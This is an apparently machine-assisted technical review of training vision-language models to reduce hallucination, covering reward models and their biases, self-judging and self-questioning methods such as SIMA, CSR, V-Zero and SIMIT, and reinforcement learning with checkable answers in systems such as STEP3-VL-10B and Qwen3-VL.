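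Amirloo and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the prompted judge's results support it. That judge did well on both datasets, so it could recognize the better answers without learning either editor's habits. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source can't reveal the problem, because those pairs contain the same traces of editing.

The weakness became more serious in reinforcement learning, where they used reward models based on LLaVA-1.6-7B. With the POVID-trained reward model, the policy's answers collapsed under both algorithms they tried. None of the policy's answers contain GPT-4V's edits, so the reward model's preference for unedited text gives no useful guidance. DPO on the same POVID pairs had worked without collapse.

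The reward model trained on VLFeedback kept reinforcement learning stable, but the results did not reliably beat DPO. Of the two reinforcement learning algorithms, the one that did better on most tests scored 87.5 on POPE, compared with 88.1 for DPO trained on POVID, and 67.2 on object recall, compared with 73.5. On LLaVA-Bench it scored 80.2, above DPO's 78.1 but below the untrained model's 80.9. Policies that earned higher rewards did not do better on the tests.

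### Reward benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare scorers on shared sets of labeled pairs. VL-RewardBench covers general instructions, hallucination and reasoning, with labels from people and from AI models that people checked in part. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs and also covers knowledge, safety and visual question answering. A newer version, MMRB2, includes generated and edited images. On VL-RewardBench, the average of the three categories was:

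| Scorer | Source of training labels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | Evaluation examples | 46.6% |
| MM-RLHF reward model, 7B | People | 50.2% |
| Self-trained Llama judge, 11B | Its own outputs | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | None (prompted) | 62.4% |
| Linear scorer on Qwen3-VL-32B | Automatically altered captions | 64.9% |
| UnifiedReward on LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Existing evaluation data | 66.5% |
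| UnifiedReward on Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Existing evaluation data | 79.3% |

The MM-RLHF reward model scored 11 points above GPT-4o on the reward model's own dataset but 12 points below it on this test, although its paper describes the two as comparable on both. The starting model matters as much as the labels. Changing UnifiedReward's base model from LLaVA-OneVision-7B to the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its average from 66.5% to 75.4%.

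Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained the Llama judge in the table. For captions and other long answers, the model writes an answer and then a version with deliberate errors. For questions with short answers, it responds many times, and the most common answer is used as the better one in a pair if at least five responses agree. The judge then compares each pair in both orders and explains its decisions. Training uses only the explanations from pairs it judged correctly both times, which removes cases where it favored an answer because it came first.

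After four rounds, the average on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8% (the paper's abstract gives 51%). On Multimodal RewardBench it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, far below GPT-4o's 71.3%. The biggest gain was on general instructions, from 29.7% to 50.3%. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, majority voting will label that mistake as correct.

### Does a better rank mean better answers?

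The linear scorer comes from Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They left an existing VLM unchanged and trained one weight vector $w$ to score its internal representation of an answer:

$$s(x,y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$ at a middle layer of the network. The smallest version has 2,048 trainable parameters. Most training pairs consist of a caption from the web and a copy with one change, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. A program produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core, without an annotator or a judge. However, the researchers used one labeled benchmark to choose the layer.

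Their more important finding is that a scorer's benchmark rank did not predict how much it helped in best-of-N selection, where they sampled 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts and had the scorer pick the best one. On difficult questions about photographs, where the most common answer was often wrong, the 2B scorer beat majority voting by 10.8 points and the 8B scorer beat it by 7.2, although the 8B scorer ranked higher on VL-RewardBench. Picking the answer that an untrained VLM rated most likely gained 9.2 points. On MathVista and MMMU, majority voting did better than the trained scorers.

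They then trained a scorer on the VLM's own successes and failures, using simple programs to check the answers. When this scorer chose among captions, the share with an invented object was 5.1 points lower than in the VLM's ordinary output. The scorers trained on altered web captions had not improved on that output. Yet the new scorer's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier scorers, probably because the benchmark compares answers from other models, while selection requires telling apart the answers of a single model. The improvement in captions is also narrower than the figure suggests, because CHAIR both supplied the training labels and measured the result.

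Reward benchmarks can still be useful for some kinds of judge. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result in which judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation above 0.9 with their success at selecting answers on MMMU-Pro. Those judges wrote out their reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues studied small scorers that output only a number.

Selecting good answers is also different from providing good training data. In one round of DPO on the VLM's own captions, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when the ordinary scorer picked the pairs, to 41.4% when the checking programs supplied the labels, and to 41.2% with random pairs. Random pairs therefore achieved about three-fifths of the largest reduction without any scoring. Most studies of external scorers omit this control, so some of the gains they credit to the scorer may come from the rest of the training.

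### Length, style and text-only cues

Li and colleagues warn in their VLFeedback paper that GPT-4V may favor long but inaccurate answers. To test how much length alone could explain their results, they always chose the longest answer as the preferred one. This raised the MM-Vet score by 1.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the pairs based on GPT-4V's ratings, and lowered the MME perception score from 1,439 to 1,334. Length alone therefore does not explain the gains, but GPT-4V's ratings may still have been biased toward longer answers.

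The direction of a length bias can be hard to predict. In the 2026 study, linear scorers trained on the same kind of altered captions got 99.8% on Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias questions with a 2B model and 19% with an 8B model. The researchers traced this gap to length, which one scorer rewarded and the other penalized. A model trained with DPO can also score an answer by summing its log-ratios over the tokens, but this sum tends to favor short answers. When Yu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 answers, the selected answers were 7.7 words shorter than average. When they divided the sum by the number of tokens, the selected answers were 3.9 words longer than average.

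Style can mislead a scorer even more. The 2026 study also trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, and consistently picked captions with more hallucinations. It had probably learned to recognize human writing, which doesn't help it judge which of two model-written captions is more accurate. Sampling both answers from one model, as RLAIF-V does, or changing a single fact in an answer avoids most of this problem.

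Ratings on different qualities can also influence each other. In VLFeedback, the scores for helpfulness and faithfulness had almost the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that answers that seemed helpful also got higher faithfulness scores. GPT-4V gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5, while the next-best model got 3.95. GPT-4V may deserve this lead, since it was the strongest model in the pool, but its ratings of its own answers are not enough to confirm that.

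A judge can also choose the more plausible text without checking the image. One of Lin and colleagues' examples changes a downtown of glass skyscrapers into a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories that "absorb the evening moonlight". A reader could reject the second version without seeing the photograph. A judge trained on many such pairs may learn to spot odd descriptions but still miss false ones that sound ordinary.

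A judge given the image can still misread it. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. For their own hallucination test, they instead gave text-only GPT-4 a description of each image, averaging 706 words, that people had corrected and extended. People agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench, whose text about each image is much shorter. Preparing such descriptions is practical for a test with 120 images, but not for a training set with tens of thousands.

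A training set can be checked with less work by scoring a sample of pairs twice, once with the correct image and once with a blank or unrelated one. A label that stays the same without the correct image may still be right, because some errors are obvious from the text. But if nearly all the labels stay the same, they contain little information about the images, and the VLM can learn the judge's text-only preferences from them.

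## Letting the model judge its own answers and set its own questions

A separately trained judge takes time to build and may fail on unfamiliar data. The model being trained can instead compare its own answers and write the questions. In SeVa and STIC, the model wrote both answers, but a fixed rule decided which was better.

### Comparing two of its own answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, had LLaVA-1.5 choose between pairs of its own answers. Their method, SIMA, takes 17,000 images and questions from LLaVA-Instruct and works as follows:

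1. The model answers each question twice, once with greedy decoding and once with some randomness.
2. The same model receives a critic prompt containing the image, the question, both answers, the dataset's reference answer and two worked examples of a comparison.
3. The prompt asks which answer describes objects, their relationships and their attributes more accurately. The model writes a reason and names the better answer.
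4. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The paper says that SIMA needs no external models or data, but GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so they are outside information. A true detail can count against an answer if the reference answer leaves it out.

The model can also misread the reference. In one published comparison, it rejects an answer about a fruit market for mentioning a cell phone and a backpack "not present in the ground truth". The reference does mention a backpack, and so does the answer the model chooses. The paper presents this as a correct judgment. The choice may be right, because only the rejected answer mentions a phone, but the stated reason is partly false.

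On 500 pairs, the model's choices matched the researchers' own 89.8% of the time, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4V using the same prompt. Without the three visual criteria, the model's agreement fell to 78.2%. The criteria made little difference to how often the 7B model's captions included an invented object. Training lowered that share from 50.8% to 41.5% without the criteria and to 40.9% with them. The criteria made a larger difference to the MMHal-Bench score, which rose from 2.04 to 2.12 without them and to 2.30 with them.

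The reference answers were more useful for judging than for training. When the researchers trained the model to prefer them over its own answers, 47.3% of captions still had an invented object. One likely reason is that both answers in a SIMA pair share the model's style.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

A model also gives a probability to every sentence it writes, which can serve as a judgment without any critic prompt. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, combined this probability with an image check. Their method, CSR, has the model write several candidates for each sentence $s$ of an answer and scores them by

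$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the product of the sentence's token probabilities. $R_I$ is the CLIP similarity between the image and the sentence, multiplied by 100, with negative values set to 0. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The best and worst candidates continue to the next sentence. The finished answers with the highest and lowest total scores become a DPO pair. The updated model then repeats the process on the same 13,000 images and questions, for three rounds in total.

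CSR uses no reference answers, so its outside information comes from CLIP. Scoring by the model's probability alone would favor a fluent guess. If the model assigns "volleyball" a higher probability than "soccer" for the beach photograph, the sentence with the wrong sport gets the higher $R_T$.

The formula does not make it entirely clear how the two scores combine. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has an $R_T$ of about 0.01, while CLIP scores on this scale are often above 15. The CLIP score would then determine almost every comparison unless $\lambda$ is tiny or the code rescales the scores. Both scores appear to matter, since the 7B model's average over the benchmarks rose from 66.6 before training to 68.5 with the probability alone, 67.5 with CLIP alone and 72.4 with both. The method may also favor longer answers, because each extra sentence can only raise an answer's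 total.

CSR cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an invented object from 48.8% to 21.0%. An earlier self-rewarding method, in which the model rates its own answers without CLIP, cut it to 24.0%, so most of the reduction did not depend on CLIP. But the earlier method lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 61.2, while CSR raised it to 71.1.

### A full training round with self-written questions

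SIMA and CSR both start from existing questions, which teach less as the model masters them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *V-Zero*, also had the model write the questions. They trained two copies of one model, a Questioner and a Solver, on 4,000 images without any questions or answers. A round for the beach photograph could go like this, with invented votes:

1. The Questioner describes the photograph and writes a four-option question, "What are the women playing?" It immediately picks "volleyball", without reasoning.
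2. The Solver reasons through the question ten times. Seven answers say "soccer" and three say "volleyball". The majority answer becomes the label, and its share of the votes, $c$, is 0.7.
3. The Questioner receives the reward

$$r = \begin{cases}\min(c,\,1-c) & \text{if its quick answer matches the majority}\\ 0.5\,c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. Here the answers differ, so the reward is 0.35. A badly formatted question gets −1. The Questioner writes four questions per image, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.
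5. The updated Questioner writes a new question for each image, and the Solver votes ten times again. The program keeps only the questions on which the majority has 30% to 80% of the votes.
6. The Solver answers each remaining question five more times and gets 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. If three answers match, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.8 for each match and −1.2 for each of the others. Training makes the matching answers more likely.

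The reward is high for questions on which a quick first answer is wrong but careful reasoning gives a stable answer. An easy question earns 0, and a confusing question with scattered votes earns little.

Now suppose that seven of the ten answers are "volleyball". The Questioner receives a reward of 0.3, the question passes the filter, and the Solver is trained to answer "volleyball". The error goes uncaught because only the model that misread the photograph checks the answers against it.

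Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over six tests rose from 49.9 to 51.2 after one round and 51.9 after two. On the two general tests, the full method raised the average from the untrained model's 59.3 to 61.9. When Wang and colleagues froze the Questioner, that average was 58.7, lower than with no training at all. When they removed the vote filter, it was 59.8.

### Rewarding partial agreement

A majority vote treats three matching answers out of five the same as five out of five. *EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a reward that rises gradually with agreement. Each of the Solver's five answers receives $p^{0.7}$ minus a penalty for long responses, where $p$ is the share of the five answers that agree with it. Before the penalty, an answer given three times receives 0.70 and one given once receives 0.32.

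The question writer, here called the Proposer, earns the most when the answers are moderately mixed. Its reward depends on their entropy $H$, which is 0 when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(H-0.90)^2}{2 \times 0.35^2}\right)$$

A question with a three-one-one split earns 0.99. Five matching answers earn the Proposer 0.04, and five different ones earn it 0.13.

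The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 images of charts, diagrams and geometry. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, and from 68.5% to 70.5% on MathVista. With majority-vote rewards, the average over eight tests fell from 65.3 to 65.0. With the gradual reward, it rose to 66.6 when training changed only small LoRA adapters, but stayed at 65.3 when training changed all the weights. The training images included some from ChartQA, so part of the gain on that test, the largest, may come from training on similar charts.

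The paper reports similar gains for three other models, but these figures need checking. InternVL3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B each gain exactly 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU. Gains from training different models would rarely match to two decimal places on all four tests.

### When the majority is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that a model can't correct an error it doesn't detect. Answers sampled from one model are not independent evidence, so agreement among them may reflect a shared mistake.

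Suppose the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 60% and the correct answer, "soccer", 40%, and the majority answer earns a reward of 1. Under the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of "volleyball" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The probability of "volleyball" rises to 92%, and that of "soccer" falls to 8%.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied text-only models and concluded that all rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers strengthen its existing preferences, an effect they call sharpening. Training helps if confident answers tend to be correct and fails badly if they do not. In their experiments, performance first rose and later collapsed with every such reward. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on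 engineering choices.

In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) found a clear case of a shared mistake in a VLM. BAGEL-7B, a model that can both read and generate images, often calls questions from VizWiz "unanswerable" when the photograph contains the answer. They trained it with TTRL, a majority-vote method, and "unanswerable" won the vote in 99.2% of training steps. Few steps produced any learning signal, because identical answers all earn the same reward. Of the steps that did, 79.3% made "unanswerable" more likely. V-Zero's filter would drop the most one-sided votes, but it would not correct the mistake.

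Sharpening can still improve accuracy. A model's single answer may be wrong even when most of ten answers would be right, so training toward the majority answer can bring the accuracy of one answer closer to that of a vote. Training on one question can also improve answers to others, and Kaya and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from majority-vote methods in their tests to this transfer between questions.

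### Signals that do not come from a vote

One alternative is a game whose correct answer is set in advance by the program. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has copies of the model play "Who Is the Spy?" Four civilians see an image, and the spy sees a blank one. Each player gives two clues about the image, and the spy must bluff from the others' clues. The civilians then vote, earning 1 for naming the spy, −0.5 for saying they are unsure and −1 for a wrong vote. When the model is being trained to give clues, players lose points for votes cast against them.

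Thawakar and colleagues describe an earlier version of this game, which used pairs of subtly different images and required GPT-4o and Gemini to edit or regenerate pictures. The revised design uses a blank image instead, so it doesn't need those models, although the revised paper still describes editing tools as a cheap way to make data.

The program stores the spy's identity, so the reward for voting is always correct. But the program does not check whether the clues are accurate. If all the civilians mistake soccer for volleyball, their clues still match and they lose no reward.

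Vision-Zero reports that training on 2,000 computer-drawn scenes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score from 68.2 to 72.2. Thawakar and colleagues measured 68.4 for the Vision-Zero model and 68.5 for the original Qwen model. The evaluation settings may differ, but the gain is uncertain until someone explains why the two sets of results disagree.

Another alternative gives the model an easier view of the same picture. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from July, presents a method called NOPD. The model answers a question about an image with added noise, lower resolution or altered brightness. For each token, the same model also computes probabilities using the clean image. Training moves the first set of probabilities toward the second by minimizing

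$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid q, T(x))\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid q, x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $T(x)$ the damaged one, $q$ the question and $y$ an answer sampled with the damaged image. The clean-image probabilities serve as fixed targets at each step. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving the same output for every image.

Unlike SeVa, which labels whole answers, NOPD can correct the single word that noise changed without changing the rest. It has no direct way to correct an error such as "volleyball" if the model also outputs it with the clean image.

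The method nevertheless improved answers to clean images. After training on 2,100 geometry problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on new problems from the same dataset rose from 35.4% to 55.2%. The newer Qwen3.5-2B rose from 73.2% to 78.0%. Qwen3.5-2B's MathVista score rose from 76.1 to 80.4 when the clean-image model was updated at every step, but only to 76.9 when that model stayed fixed at its starting weights. Most of this gain therefore depends on targets that change during training. The paper attributes this to the model's growing ability. Qwen3.5-2B's responses on MathVista also became 58% shorter, so part of the gain may come from more efficient reasoning rather than better vision.

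A larger NOPD run used about 129,000 questions, again without answers, but relied on another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to remove questions that did not need the image. Over 12 tests, the average gain was 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 1.6 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The two newer models each got slightly worse on two tests.

### Practicing for a particular test

SIMIT, published in November 2026, avoids voting by choosing the answer before creating the image. Given a test question without its answer, BAGEL-7B writes similar questions, an answer to each and descriptions of pictures that would make those answers true. For the beach question, it might write "What is the boy holding?" with the answer "a kite", then draw a boy with a kite. For charts and documents, it fills in specifications that ordinary programs turn into images. The model checks each picture against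 its description and drops examples that seem too easy or too hard. The remaining examples are used in the prompt, for fine-tuning or both.

The label is correct if the picture comes out as planned, even if the model would have misread a similar photograph. Claude Sonnet 5, as an outside evaluator, judged 12% of SIMIT's labels wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for methods based on voting or self-judgment. SIMIT corrected 14.4% of the questions that a majority vote had got wrong, and got wrong 2.0% of those the vote had got right. The best voting method corrected 9.3% and also got 2.0% wrong.

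Another experiment supports fixing the answer first. When BAGEL wrote new questions and answers about the original test images, its average score fell by 2.1% compared with no training. With both new questions and new images, it rose by 4.4%. New images also add variety, so more accurate labels may not explain the whole difference.

The full method raised scores on 17 benchmarks by an average of 7.2% in relative terms, but a few tests account for much of that gain. When examples were given only in the prompt, the average gain was 7.0%, and 3.2 points of it came from NoCaps, a captioning test. NoCaps scores captions by how closely they match human wording, so examples in the right style can raise the score without improving the model's vision.

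SIMIT adapts the model to a particular test more than it improves the model in general. Training for one benchmark raised scores by 4.3% on other benchmarks in the same domain and by 0.5% on benchmarks in other domains. SIMIT uses the test's images and questions, so its results are not comparable with those of models tested without prior exposure to them. It also takes 25 to 55 times as long as answering directly.

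### When the gains stop

SIMA trained the 13B model for three rounds, with new questions each time. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.6% to 45.8% after the first round, then barely changed after the second (45.3%) and third (45.4%). CSR's gains also shrank over its three rounds. The chosen and rejected answers became closer in CLIP score, so the model had less to learn from each new pair.

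V-Zero's average score was still rising after two rounds with the 7B model, although its MathVerse score fell from 43.9 to 42.6 in the second round. The 3B model went from 43.2 to 43.9 and then 43.8. In Vision-Zero, training only the clue-giving stopped helping early because the reward depended on voters who were not improving. Alternating between training the clue-giving and training the voting led to a final score about 2 points higher on a logic test.

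Two or three rounds are too few to show whether VLMs also suffer the later collapse that He and colleagues found in text models. They report that small, specialized datasets prevented the collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. The VLM experiments with a few thousand images may therefore be less prone to collapse, and larger runs could behave differently.

### Self-training against labeled data

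Several studies compared self-training with reinforcement learning on known correct answers:

| Method and model | Test | Before | Self-training | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Zero, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of six tests | 49.9 | 51.9 | 50.8 |
| Vision-Zero, InternVL3-8B | Average of six reasoning tests | 34.7 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| NOPD, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | 68.4 | 75.8 | 72.3 |
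| NOPD, Qwen3.5-2B | Geometry3K | 73.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

These results show that adding labels is not always the better choice, but the margins depend on the benchmark, baseline and domain. More than half of V-Zero's lead comes from MMMU, and the labeled data did better on MathVista (70.3 compared with 69.2). V-Zero's labeled baseline may also be weak, because the NOPD experiments reached 72.3 on MathVista by training the same model on only 2,100 labeled problems. SIMIT's examples did better than human-annotated ones in some domains and worse in others.

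All of these models had also gone through instruction tuning, so self-training added to earlier supervision instead of replacing it. A developer can test whether that supervision was enough by sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred labeled questions. If the answers that nine or ten samples agree on are often wrong, training on agreement will reinforce those mistakes.

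## Using questions whose answers can be checked

If a model answers "volleyball" to the beach question most of the time, rewarding agreement makes the mistake more common. Checking against a known answer prevents this, because "soccer" earns the reward even if the model gives it only one time in ten. Nobody has to compare two answers either. Exam problems, charts drawn from tables, and photographs with labeled objects come with known answers, so a program or another model can check the responses. Developers use such questions to build preference pairs and to reward a model directly in reinforcement learning.

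### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the stored one. This takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "12 percent" instead of "12%". In *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026), replacing string matching with a judge model raised the average scores of five models with about half a billion parameters by 4.7 to 6.7 points on five tests of reading text, charts and documents. Some of that increase may come from the judge being too lenient. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes another remedy, which is to specify the answer format in the prompt so that simple rules can extract the answer.

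When the task is to locate an object, the usual check is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $A$ shares with the true box $B$, divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the true box around the soccer ball is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. Unlike exact match, IoU gives partial credit for a near miss. But it is 0 whenever the boxes don't overlap, however far apart they are. For tasks that ask for a point, developers can use the distance to the correct point instead.

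The third kind of check uses a model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer. For STEP3-VL-10B, StepFun used GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, this model handles unusual formatting, different ways of writing the same expression and imperfect reference answers better than string matching does. It can still make mistakes, but comparing an answer with a reference is easier than rating it without one.

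### How eight rollouts become relative rewards

A reward of 1 for a correct answer does not say how much the model should change. Many methods therefore compare several rollouts for the same question. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a model for scientific work from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the leave-one-out version. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the relative reward of rollout $i$, called its advantage, is

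$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

A rollout's advantage is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose the question is how many people in a beach photograph are playing volleyball, the stored answer is six, and three of eight rollouts say six. For each correct rollout, two of the other seven are also correct, so its advantage is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. For each wrong one, three of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. Training makes every token in the correct rollouts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to each rollout's advantage.

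| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 3 | +0.71 | −0.43 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

If all 8 rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, even though sampling the answers takes as much compute as for any other question. If $k$ rollouts are correct, the positive advantages add up to $k(8-k)/7$, which is largest when half the rollouts are correct. Developers therefore select questions by difficulty.

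StepFun uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the value function, predicts the reward from each point in the answer. PPO does not compare rollouts with each other. With StepFun's settings and a reward that arrives only at the end, the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. A question that the model always solves still teaches it little, because the value function learns to predict success.

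### Sorting answers into preference pairs

Known answers can also supply pairs for preference training. MMPR, a dataset from the developers of the InternVL models, contains two kinds of pair, one of which comes from questions with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each question, and a program checks their final answers. Each pair has a correct solution as the chosen answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer. The eight rollouts above could give up to 15 pairs, since each of the three correct ones can be paired with each of the five wrong ones. Questions that the model always or never solves give no pairs, so this method also filters out questions that are too easy or too hard for the model.

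Open-ended questions have no final answer to check, so for these MMPR uses a method similar to BDHS. A program cuts off the model's response partway through, and the model finishes it without the image. The original response is the chosen answer, and the new version is the rejected one. For example, the model may complete "The women are chasing a" with "soccer ball" when it has the image and "volleyball" when it doesn't.

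Like SeVa, this method assumes that the model answers better when it is given the image. This assumption is least likely to hold when the first half already describes most of the scene.

### How StepFun chose its questions

STEP3-VL-10B, from January 2026, shows how much selection comes before reinforcement learning. StepFun collected questions on mathematics, science, charts, puzzles, recognition and locating objects from open datasets and its own school materials. Three filters decided which ones to keep:

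1. GPT-OSS-120B verifies each question four times independently, and a question stays only if all four passes agree.
2. An early version of STEP3-VL-10B assesses whether the image and the question contribute to each other. StepFun removes questions whose image is redundant or does not match.
3. The program samples 24 rollouts and keeps the question only if some are correct and some are wrong.

Each filter has a weakness. GPT-OSS-120B takes only text as input, so agreement across four passes cannot confirm that the stored answer matches the image. The second filter depends on the judgment of a model that is still being trained. The third takes a lot of compute, since screening 100,000 candidates would require 2.4 million rollouts before training starts.

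A question that passes the third filter may also still not produce a useful group of rollouts during training. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 71% chance of answering correctly at least once in 24 attempts. StepFun samples 16 rollouts per question during training, and all 16 would be wrong 44% of the time if the model had not improved.

Reinforcement learning then ran for 1,400 iterations in three stages:

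| Stage | Questions per iteration | Rollouts per question | Iterations | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions | 512 | 16 | 600 | 4,915,200 |
| Open-ended questions | 512 | 8 | 300 | 1,228,800 |
| Combining several attempts | 64 | 16 | 500 | 512,000 |

The first stage thus used about 4.9 million rollouts and the second about 1.2 million. In the third stage, the model learned to read a set of earlier attempts at a checkable question and write a better answer. StepFun reused the 24 rollouts from the difficulty filter as these attempts and kept only questions that the model still sometimes got wrong after reading them.

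During the first stage, test scores rose quickly for 200 iterations and then more slowly, and the average reward was still rising as it neared 0.8. Responses to reasoning problems became longer, while responses to tasks such as reading text or locating objects became shorter. StepFun says the latter became shorter because training removed unnecessary exploration and made the model more consistent at giving answers it could already reach in some attempts. This resembles the sharpening that He and colleagues described, except that training uses the known answer to select which of the model's tendencies to strengthen.

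That explanation also suggests a limit, because the difficulty filter removes every question that the model failed 24 times, leaving no direct practice at this stage on problems the model cannot yet solve. StepFun also kept the image encoder frozen throughout reinforcement learning, so this training could not recover details that the encoder blurs.

For the open-ended stage, StepFun selected questions without a definite answer, and its strongest internal models wrote reference responses. A reward model compares each rollout with the reference and reasons about the difference before giving a score. Other models penalize language switching and unjustified certainty, and an invented citation or link sets the reward to zero. StepFun calls this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, although models write the references and do the scoring.

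### What other developers do with known answers

Three other systems use checkable answers at different points in training:

| System | Instruction data | Use of checkable answers | Other later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2 to 235 billion parameters) | About 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only | Reinforcement learning on about 30,000 questions | Reinforcement learning on general tasks, with rules and judges |
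| Intern-S2-Preview (397 billion) | A broad mixture, checked by models and human experts | Reinforcement learning with 8,192 rollouts per batch | Separate training on tasks that involve tools, then distillation |
| VisionPsy-Nano (0.46 billion) | About 6 million examples, then a mixture of 7.5 million, then 1.7 million targeted ones plus 2 million repeated ones | Filtering the teacher's output | About 50,000 preference and replay examples |

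The Qwen team filters questions twice. First, an early version of the largest model answers each image question 16 times, and the team discards any question the model never answers correctly. The team then uses small experiments to identify data sources that offer little room for improvement. Before training each model in the family, the team has that model answer every remaining question 16 times and drops those it gets right more than 90% of the time (15 or 16 correct answers).

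Only the second filter adapts to each model. A problem that the 235-billion-parameter model solves once in 16 attempts may be too hard for the 2-billion-parameter version, so some of the small models' rollouts probably go to questions they never solve.

Intern-S2-Preview filters during training instead. When all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward, the program discards the group and samples another. This wastes the discarded rollouts, but the selection always fits the model's current ability, whereas a filter applied once becomes outdated as the model improves.

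VisionPsy-Nano, a model for phones, was trained without reinforcement learning. Hashmi and colleagues had the model answer every question in their training pool and collected the ones it got wrong, provided the stored answer was reliable. A teacher model, Qwen3.6-27B, then wrote explanations, rewordings and harder questions based on these failures. The researchers accepted an explanation only if it led to the stored answer. They also had the teacher answer each new example from the image several times and required its answers to agree, which catches unstable answers but not consistent mistakes.

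Fine-tuning on these targeted examples raised the average score for documents and text reading from 70.9 to 72.5, while fine-tuning the same starting model on the same amount of randomly chosen data lowered it to 70.3. The targeted data hardly changed scores in the other three areas. VisionPsy-Nano's average over 17 tests rose 7.4 points in total, from 54.9 to 62.3, but 5.1 of those points came earlier, from ordinary instruction tuning on the first 6 million examples.

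### A judge's reward against a computed one

A model can be rewarded by checking its answers against known ones or by using a judge model's scores, which don't require known answers. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly, though for models that generate videos instead of answering in text. In its tasks, the model must show the solution to a visual puzzle, for example by moving an object through a maze.

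A program creates each puzzle and stores its solution. To score a video, another program finds the relevant objects, measures properties such as position, color and number, and compares them with the solution. For strict rules, such as not crossing a maze's walls, it multiplies the partial scores, so one violation sharply lowers the total.

The researchers started from one video model and trained separate copies on the same 50,000 examples. The two reinforcement learning runs differed only in the source of the reward:

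| Further training | All tasks | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.503 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Reward from a judge, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.345 |
| Computed reward | 0.548 | 0.719 | 0.377 |

The computed reward produced about twice the gain that the judge did. Training with the judge did little better overall than supervised fine-tuning, and the score dropped temporarily partway through.

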